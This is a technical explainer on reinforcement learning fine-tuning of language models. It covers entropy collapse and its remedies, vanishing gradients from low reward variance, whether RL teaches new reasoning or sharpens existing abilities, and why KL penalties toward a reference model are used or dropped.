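Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and one leads to a reward of 1 while the others lead to 0. If the rewarded token is the most likely one, the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then 0.31, so entropy falls. If the rewarded token is the least likely one, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, the covariance is −0.15, and entropy rises.

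A pretrained model is usually closer to the first case, because the answers it favours tend to be correct. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance for whole responses from Qwen2.5-7B stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easier problems. An untrained policy has no such link between confidence and correctness. Starting from a strong model therefore lowers the initial entropy and speeds up its decline.

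For a single sampled token, the dividing line is a probability of e^(−H). According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding a token above this line lowers the entropy, and rewarding one below it raises the entropy. In the three-token example the line is at 0.45. Penalties have the opposite effects, which gives four cases:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
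|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Penalized | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) confirmed all four in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* by changing the clipping for the tokens in one cell at a time.

Most sampled tokens are likely ones, so the cases in the left column are the most common, and rewards should cause the collapse. Jin and colleagues tested this by training on subsets of tokens chosen by advantage. Training only on tokens with positive or zero advantages gave an entropy of 0.015, slightly below GRPO's 0.018, while training only on those with negative or zero advantages gave 0.884. Both runs were about two to three points less accurate on mathematics than GRPO, so rewards and penalties are both useful even though rewards lower entropy and penalties raise it.

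### The tokens where uncertainty matters

An entropy bonus treats all positions in a response alike, but they play different roles. Wang and colleagues found that entropy in Qwen3-8B's responses was typically high at words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "suppose", "since" and "however", and low at word endings and fragments of code or formulas. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) similarly found that models tend to check and correct their own work where entropy is high.

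Wang and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's distribution over tokens when raised. Raising it only at the fifth of positions where the model was most uncertain gave much better results than raising it only at the other positions, which could produce nonsense. They tested models that were already trained, but the result suggests that an equal entropy bonus at every position adds randomness mostly where it doesn't help.

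The uncertain positions also provide much of the learning signal. Wang and colleagues compared updating the model on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy with updating it on all tokens. Qwen3-8B did about equally well either way. With only the high-entropy tokens, the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 5 points higher on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher. Training on only the other 80% gave much worse results, partly because gradients are very small where the model is nearly certain of the next token.

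The advantage may depend on model size. In tests by other groups on models of up to 7 billion parameters, the same method ranged from slightly better to slightly worse than using every token. The method doesn't restore lost entropy, since it only limits the usual updates to certain tokens.

### Entropy among plausible tokens

One remedy, Shen's AEnt, keeps the bonus but leaves out the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest before measuring entropy. It also raises the weight of the bonus when this entropy falls below a lower limit and reduces the weight when it exceeds an upper one.

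On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model averaged 45.0% with GRPO, 45.2% with the standard bonus and 46.8% with AEnt. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 61.6%, 62.5% and 64.4%. Shen picked each method's best checkpoint by its test scores, so all the figures are somewhat inflated. In a separate test, replacing the adjustable weight with a fixed one gave similar accuracy, but entropy and response length grew out of control. The adjustable weight therefore seems to matter more for controlling response length than for accuracy.

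TRE stands for "trust region entropy", although its trust region is a set of plausible tokens, not a limit on policy change. The better of its two versions uses the smallest set of tokens that holds 99% of the probability. When one token holds that much alone, the bonus switches off. Huang and colleagues compared it with PPO and other methods. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Model and task | PPO | Standard bonus | Top 20% of tokens by entropy | KL-Cov | TRE |
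|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 57.0 | 56.6 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1.5B, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 62.8 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| 7B, mathematics | 73.5 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| 7B, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 75.3 |

TRE also produced the highest rewards in preference fine-tuning. Raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% lowered the smaller model's Countdown accuracy from 67.0% to 65.7%, which supports the view that the harm comes from the tail of the distribution.

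SIREN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, restricts the bonus to plausible tokens at the most uncertain positions. It also penalizes the squared difference from the entropy at the start of training, rather than always rewarding higher entropy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 44.5% for the standard bonus. Without the entropy target, entropy rose far too high even at a weight of 0.0001, and accuracy fell to 30.6%.

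That result is hard to reconcile with TRE, which has no target and was mostly stable. One possible explanation is that the set of plausible tokens grows as the distribution flattens, which gradually loosens the restriction. TRE's other version, which always flattens the top two tokens, became unstable on Countdown for a while.

### Limiting or reweighting the updates

Cui and colleagues instead limit the updates that reduce entropy most. They give each sampled token a score:

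(log p − average log p) × (A − average A)

In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Clip-Cov randomly selects some high-scoring tokens, about 0.02% of all tokens, and excludes them from the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but penalizes the policy for moving away from the behaviour policy on those tokens.

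The highest scores belong to rare tokens in wrong answers. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.4 and the average advantage is 0. A near-certain token with an advantage of 1 scores 0.4, while a token with a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of −1 scores 6.5. The two methods therefore mainly prevent these rare tokens from disappearing. They do little to restrain rewards for likely tokens, which Jin and colleagues identified as the main cause of collapse.

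In the original experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.4%, and KL-Cov raised it to 40.6%. On a 32-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov raised it from 45.8% to 50.3%, and KL-Cov raised it to 52.2%. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO did.

Jin and colleagues' own remedy, positive-advantage reweighting, multiplies the loss for rewarded tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. In the version that responds to entropy, the weight starts at 0, rises by 0.05 whenever entropy is above 0.2, and falls by 0.05 whenever it is below. They compared the remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained only on mathematics:

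| Method | Entropy | Mathematics, average accuracy (%) | Mathematics, solved at least once in 64 tries (%) | Coding, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| Upper clipping limit of 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| Standard bonus, on only below 0.366 nats | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 7.6 |
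| Ignoring a few random rewarded tokens | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 8.8 |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 6.9 |
| Entropy term added to the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 11.8 |

Average accuracy on mathematics hardly depends on entropy. The last method, from *Reasoning with Exploration*, has the lowest entropy and nearly the highest accuracy. It rewards a sampled token more when the model was uncertain, which makes that token more likely and reduces the uncertainty. Ignoring rewarded tokens chosen at random gave about the same accuracy as Clip-Cov, so selecting tokens by covariance may not be necessary.

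Higher entropy raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 tries by about 2 to 5 percentage points over GRPO. But in coding, which wasn't part of the training, the two methods with the lowest entropy were the most accurate.

Later results are also evidence against treating entropy as a goal in itself. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model it trained still solved 71.0% of MATH 500. A model of the same size trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its responses reached the length limit without giving an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training failures, reports that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it, and that falling entropy sometimes reflected useful learning.

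### What remains of the original reason

A language model can also settle on a mediocre answer before it has tried better ones. But pretraining has already ruled out most bad tokens, so training only needs to preserve the few plausible alternatives at points where the choice matters. The standard entropy bonus instead applies to every token at every position. If a trainer uses one at all, it is sensible to restrict it to plausible tokens and switch it off once entropy is high enough.

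Whether a run needs any entropy control depends on its purpose. A developer who wants one reliable answer per question may lose little when entropy falls, as long as accuracy on new problems is still rising. The case for preserving entropy is stronger when the model will make many attempts at each problem, or when training will continue on harder problems that require approaches the model now rarely tries.

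## Can training reach answers that the pretrained model almost never gives?

Training can make a rare answer common if the model samples it often enough to learn from it, or if the answer combines skills the model already has. But in most published comparisons, reinforcement learning has mainly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. PPO explores only by sampling from its own policy, so pretraining determines which useful attempts the model is likely to make.

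### How often a group contains a success

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the trainer samples 16 responses. The chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 0.016

so about 1.6% of such groups contain a success. In the other 98.4%, every reward is 0, so every advantage in RLOO and GRPO is 0 too, and the group teaches the model nothing. A batch of 64 equally hard prompts would contain one useful group on average. At a success rate of 10%, about 81% of groups would contain a success.

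A critic hardly changes this. An accurate one would predict a value of 0.001, which gives each failure an advantage of only −0.001.

### Vanishing gradients

The problem would remain even if a trainer could average over unlimited samples, as Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For a prompt x, let V(x) be the model's expected reward and σ the standard deviation of the reward across its responses. For rewards between −1 and 1,

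‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 T K σ^(2/3)

where T is the response length and K measures how strongly the network's parameters can change its logits. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound. If all the likely responses are equally bad, the gradient is as small as if they were all equally good.

Subtracting the average reward V(x) as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The gradient is then the average of (R − V(x)) ∇log π(y | x) over sampled responses. If nearly all responses earn about the same reward, R − V(x) is close to zero for nearly all of them. A much better response may exist, but it contributes only in proportion to its tiny probability. A huge gradient can't make up for this, because the gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a limited length.

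Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the trainer supplies the correct response, so the gradient isn't multiplied by the probability that the model would have written it. Adam doesn't solve the problem for reinforcement learning because it rescales the update for the whole batch, so prompts with tiny gradients still contribute little compared with the others.

Razin and colleagues used PPO to train two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on the seven text-generation datasets from Ramamurthy and colleagues' benchmark. On three of the datasets, the pretrained model earned low and almost constant rewards for many prompts. PPO changed the rewards for these prompts less than for others. On ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's rewards (σ) and its change in reward was 0.46 for PPO and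 0.16 for supervised fine-tuning. PPO also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets where more prompts had a small σ.

Poor sampling could also explain these results, so the researchers turned to classification tasks with few enough possible outputs to calculate the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to divide its probability among several random labels per example, then rewarded a label outside that set for some examples. Reinforcement learning could not achieve high rewards on those examples in a reasonable time, whereas supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/σ², while the time supervised fine-tuning needs grows at most as fast as log(1/σ). Making σ ten times smaller therefore multiplies the first bound by 100 but only adds a constant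 to the second.

A short phase of supervised fine-tuning improved PPO's reward on the affected datasets, but higher learning rates, higher temperatures and entropy bonuses did not. On the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, fine-tuning on 1% of the examples for 40% of the usual steps let PPO reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full fine-tuning. A few examples can make rewarded responses likely enough to sample, at least for small models and the automatic rewards used here.

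Machine translation researchers had raised a similar concern earlier. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, concluded that reinforcement learning probably helps only where the pretrained model is already close to producing the correct translation. They suspected that some reported gains came from a more peaked output distribution, regardless of the reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested more settings and found evidence against that suspicion, but also found that exploration mattered.

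### Reward models that barely separate good answers from bad

A reward model can also cause a small σ. Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs a model ranks correctly. A reward model that scores every good response 0.51 and every bad one 0.50 ranks them perfectly but provides almost no gradient.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, the paper also proves that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one.

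They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They then shrank the differences between this "true" reward's scores without changing any ranking, which reduced its variance across the starting policy's responses from 0.256 to 0.111. Training on the compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on learned reward models that ranked at most 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one learned model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

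Accuracy still matters in longer runs, when the policy can start to exploit a reward model's mistakes. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These figures are imprecise because the comparison included only a handful of reward models. In a separate test, which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained, because variance depends on the responses a policy gives.

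GRPO's scaling of rewards within a group magnifies small differences, but it can't create one when all the rewards are equal.

### Does training add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to measure how many problems it can reach. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.005, the chance is 0.5% with one attempt and 72% with 256.

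Training can raise single-attempt accuracy while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with verifiable rewards to their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the starting models typically solved more when given many. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

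The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 new competition problems and on MATH 500. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Competition, 1 attempt | Competition, 256 attempts | MATH 500, 1 attempt | MATH 500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
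| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

In these runs, PPO and early GRPO hardly changed the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts. The sampling error for 821 problems is about 1.6 percentage points, so only the drop after 450 steps of GRPO is clearly larger than chance. Single-attempt accuracy improved greatly throughout.

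On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

Pass@k can't prove that an ability is absent. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it may not be zero. In mathematics, some successes are lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 problems. Luck is a smaller concern in programming, where a solution has to pass many tests.

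The claim that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model also relies on perplexity, which showed that the base model could predict the trained model's responses fairly well. But this test used only two problems, and low perplexity doesn't make a whole response likely. At a perplexity of 1.2 per token, a particular 1,000-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. Low perplexity can show that the style and steps are typical of the base model, but not that the base model would produce the complete solution in a practical number of attempts.

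Entropy collapse only partly explains why the trained model solves fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts at each problem. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. It didn't have to discover those solutions by sampling.

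Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results in *The Invisible Leash?* and found that more questions lost a verified solution than gained one.

*ProRL* (2025), from a group at NVIDIA, argues that longer reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even when sampled many times. A related report from the group, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems from five areas. Average scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

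These gains don't settle the dispute, because the report measures average scores and doesn't compare pass@k with the starting model's. Some of the improvement on puzzles also came from learning the required answer format. The model often made no meaningful progress on several harder puzzle categories, which the report attributes to missing skills or background knowledge.

### How many successes a run needs

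Small models whose full training history is known allow a cleaner test. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 9 million text puzzles. In one kind of puzzle, a key normally opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, switching to the hammer is the better choice. They controlled how often the training puzzles showed this switch, then trained the models further with GRPO.

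Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in 1 in 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in at most 1 in 232. Training even reduced the switch's remaining probability by a quarter to a half, because the key still worked most of the time and kept earning rewards.

The expected number of groups with at least one successful switch predicted which runs would learn. One in ten runs learned when this number was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80. At a rate of 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned with four to eight times as much training, compared with a predicted 15.1.

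If the same threshold applied to the problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, training would need about 2,200 groups of 16, or 35,000 responses. This is a rough illustration, because the threshold changed with the learning rate, optimizer and model size, and the largest model had just 85 million parameters.

Dividing a fixed number of attempts into larger groups can make learning less likely, because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 learned with groups of 256.

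A run usually learned to switch to the alternative tool on all nine tested rules or on none. In one run, the model never tried that tool on one of the rules during training, but its probability of switching on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. Training can therefore reach an answer the model has never sampled if the same skill succeeds often enough on other problems.

### Building new solutions from familiar steps

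Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found stronger evidence of new procedures. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a string to a target symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can rewrite "bae" directly as "a". These shortcuts became common only after thousands of training iterations, long after the first gains on easy problems.

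Models pretrained on long chains of rule applications learned shortcuts, whereas models pretrained on a similar number of mostly isolated reductions did much worse.

The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After supervised fine-tuning on single steps, the model rarely solved the over-length problems, even in 1,024 attempts. With GRPO, it then solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, using 16 attempts per problem. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

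The token limit made these problems hard, and the starting models already knew the individual steps. The experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning can build a new, shorter procedure from known parts, but not that it can supply a missing fact or an unfamiliar basic step. A run of a few hundred training steps may improve existing solutions but end before new combinations appear, which helps to reconcile these results with those of Yue and colleagues.

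### Coverage of good answers

Theorists describe how well a starting model supports this learning by its coverage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define it as

C = Eₓ[ 1 / π(best responses to x | x) ]

where the average is over prompts. For each prompt, the fraction is the expected number of attempts until the model gives a best response, so a lower C is better. A few hard prompts can dominate it. If a model always solves 999 prompts and solves one other prompt once in a million attempts, C is about 1,000.

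If we sample N responses from the base model and keep the best one, the probability of missing a best response is at most C/N. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can need exponentially more samples than this. In their example, C starts at no more than 6, but to get within ε of the best possible reward, the policy passes through a stage where C has grown exponentially in 1/√ε, even with exact gradients. They call this coverage collapse.

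The best answer can lose probability even as the average reward rises. Suppose three answers earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20. The average reward is 0.725, and the best answer has the largest advantage over it, 0.275. At a learning rate of 1, each answer's expected logit update is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so the best answer's logit rises by only 0.014, while the second answer's rises by 0.131. After one update, the best answer's probability has fallen from 5% to 4.7%, and the average reward has risen to 0.76.

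This mechanism occurs only when rewards have more than two levels. If the reward is 0 or 1 and every answer has its own parameters, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer, so small steps along the exact gradient can't lower that probability. In a real language model, sampling noise and shared parameters can still make correct answers to some prompts rarer. In Huang and colleagues' example, penalizing moves away from the base model doesn't prevent coverage collapse, but periodically updating the reference model helps.

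Other theory implies that a poor starting model can severely limit what training achieves. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from final outcomes may need exponentially many reward evaluations to improve much on the base model. This rules out a general guarantee of efficient improvement, but typical problems may be easier.

Experiments suggest that coverage matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that had first learned the correct derivation from examples reached about 85% exact matches after reinforcement learning, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. *TailSFT* (2026) recommends checking coverage before training with pass@K, where K is close to the number of responses the trainer will sample. If pass@K is near zero, supervised examples, easier related problems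 or the stored prefixes that Setlur and colleagues used are likely to help more than repeating the same prompts a few times.

### Predicting where training will help most

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, propose a criterion for choosing when in pretraining to start reinforcement learning. They predict that the gain is proportional to S × H. S measures how well the training update matches the value gradient, which describes how small changes in the network's internal state would affect future reward. H measures how much reward the model could gain by favouring the better responses it already produces:

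H = (1/α) log E[e^(αR)] − E[R]

The positive constant α sets how strongly the formula favours high rewards. With α = 1 and a reward of 0 or 1, H is 0.0007 at a 0.1% success rate, 0.12 at 50% and 0.004 at 99%. Reinforcement learning should therefore help most when a model succeeds sometimes but not always. For small α, H is about α/2 times the reward variance, so it captures much the same condition as Razin and colleagues' theorem.

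Asadulaev and colleagues tested the criterion on 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Each checkpoint learned to copy one of four labels during 10 to 30 GRPO steps. The predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60, which is promising for choosing between checkpoints. But the reward was the probability of the correct label, which gives a useful signal even when the model never samples that label. The test therefore can't show whether the criterion predicts success on problems where correct answers are rare and a failed attempt gets no reward.

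## Why add a penalty for leaving the starting model when PPO already limits each step?

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the latest batch, whereas the reference penalty limits how far it moves from the model that training started with. Over hundreds of batches, small moves that clipping allows can add up to a large move from the starting model. The penalty makes sense only if the starting model has abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Many recent recipes for reasoning models leave the penalty out, and the evidence on what the models lose as a result is mixed.

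### Two anchors

Clipping compares the new policy with the behaviour policy, which changes with each batch. In *DAPO*'s (2025) algorithm, for example, each training step begins by copying the current policy into the "old" policy, which then generates the responses. The clipping range is therefore centred on the policy that the last batch produced, whereas the reference model never changes.

Suppose a model begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the reward model slightly favours such answers. If each batch makes this opening 20% more likely, which a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 permits, its probability reaches 6% after 10 batches, 38% after 20 and 95% after 25. If we count all other openings as one alternative, no single batch changes the distribution by more than 0.11 nats of KL divergence. InstructGPT's PPO run had about 500 batches, but after only 25 the policy in this example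 is already 4.2 nats from the reference model.

The reference penalty grows with this total drift. In its usual form, it subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward for each token, where π_ref is the reference model and β is the penalty's weight. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty for "Certainly!" is zero at first, 0.04 when its probability reaches 6%, and 0.09 when it reaches 95%. A small extra reward can therefore outweigh the penalty for a small change but not for a large one.

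A KL penalty can also limit each update if it measures divergence from a recent policy instead of the starting model. The method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) penalizes divergence from the policy currently generating text, and has no penalty for leaving the reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes experiments that train from scratch and so have no reference model. Its version of GRPO instead penalizes divergence from the behaviour policy, which generated the training data, and it collapsed without this penalty when rewards were sparse. Such a penalty stabilizes updates but doesn't stop the policy from slowly drifting away from the starting model.

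An Atari agent that starts with random joystick moves has no skills to preserve, so a penalty for leaving its first policy would only slow its learning. A pretrained language model can already write fluently and recall many facts. A reward for correct mathematics answers measures little of this, so training can erode these abilities with little effect on the reward. Moving far from the starting model is also risky when a reward model supplies the score, because the policy can move towards text that the reward model scores too highly.

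Another way to limit this second risk is to stop training at a chosen KL distance from the starting model. This worked about as well as an explicit penalty in earlier findings described in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). At the same KL distance, training with the penalty produced higher reward-model scores but no more true reward.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward for response y. The penalized objective is

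J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where both sums run over all possible responses. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), we can combine the sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

The expression π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) doesn't generally add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

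The objective is then

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and traces the result to earlier work.

Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. A is wrong and earns 0, while B and C are both good and earn 1.0 and 1.2. The best policy depends on β:

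| Penalty weight β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1.0) | C (reward 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 34.3% | 46.7% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 52.1% | 47.2% |
| 0.02 | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At β = 0.2, the policy almost never gives the wrong answer but still uses both good ones. At β = 0.02, it almost always gives whichever of B and C has the slightly higher reward. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a β that suits one reward model may be far too small or too large for another.

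A strong penalty also limits how much training can improve a low success rate. If the reward is 0 or 1, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts could reach a success rate of 96% at β = 0.1, but only 13% at β = 0.2, even with unlimited training.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference multiplies each possibility's prior probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results. The formula for π* has the same structure. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and e^(r(y)/β) as the evidence. Training then brings the policy closer to the updated distribution, or posterior. This is called variational inference.

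On this view, removing the penalty removes the prior. The optimal policy then puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or divides it among several that are tied. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent it. Even if C is the best answer in the example, a model that never gives B has lost a good alternative.

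Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is valuable even for a task such as translation, where a user may want only the best output, because it shows how uncertain the model is and allows methods that compare several samples. They acknowledge that their theory gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

The collapse argument applies to the end point of training, which a short run may never approach. It is also weaker for verifiable rewards, because all correct answers usually earn the same reward. If B and C both earned 1, any mixture of them would be optimal without a penalty, so the training algorithm would determine how much variety remained.

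The penalty also does not always preserve variety. A policy that always answers B is only ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 nats from the reference model, so at β = 0.02 the penalty subtracts only 0.024 from its reward. *ARMOR* (2026) similarly warns that this form of KL penalty can let a policy collapse onto a narrow set of high-reward patterns.

### A pretrained agent in Minecraft

If the penalty protects what a model learned in pretraining, it should also help outside language. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) tested this in the video game Minecraft. The team pretrained an agent to imitate human players in about 70,000 hours of online video. A second model had inferred the players' key presses and mouse movements from the video, after training on a small amount of play in which these were recorded.

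The agent then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions to make one. The agent has to collect logs, make wooden and stone tools, smelt iron and find diamonds, and it earns rewards for items along the way.

Their algorithm was a variant of PPO with the usual clipping range, but it replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty for leaving the pretrained policy. An entropy bonus encourages random key presses, which almost never produce an iron pickaxe. The KL penalty instead encourages the agent to act like a human player when it has no reason to prefer one action. The penalty's weight started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% per iteration, so the agent could eventually move as far from human play as the reward justified.

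VPT's penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reverse of the usual order for language models. This order more strongly discourages the policy from losing rare skills. If the pretrained policy takes an action 5% of the time and training drives its probability toward zero, the usual penalty rises by only about 0.05 nats, whereas VPT's grows without limit.

An agent that started from random weights received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. The best agent, which had extra imitation training on the early game before reinforcement learning, reached a reward of about 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. When Baker and colleagues removed the KL penalty from the same set-up, progress stalled after 100,000 of about 1.3 million episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

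Baker and colleagues think the agent forgot later skills while it was learning earlier ones. Until it could reliably collect logs and make planks, knowing how to make a pickaxe earned no reward, so nothing in the reward preserved that knowledge, and clipping didn't prevent the agent from forgetting it.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers ran each version only once. They also had to lower the learning rate for the agent without the penalty from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, because at the higher rate it didn't even learn to collect logs. They suspect that the penalty also prevented large early updates while the critic was still untrained, so some of its benefit may have come from limiting individual steps. The experiment also doesn't directly compare the penalty with an entropy bonus, because they didn't try the bonus on the pretrained agent.

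Language agents can lose unrewarded skills in a similar way. The method in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) needs the model to follow instructions for several subtasks it is never directly trained on. In every run, the model gradually got worse at following these instructions, until its score fell to zero. Adding two KL losses prevented this by keeping the model's outputs on these subtasks close to the initial model's.

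### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

DAPO argues that the penalty is unnecessary for training a model to reason at length, because the model can end up far from its starting point, and so removes it. It also replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer, which is harder to exploit. The full recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from almost 0% to 50% on AIME 2024. The paper's comparison of individual techniques doesn't isolate the penalty, so we can't tell how much removing it helped.

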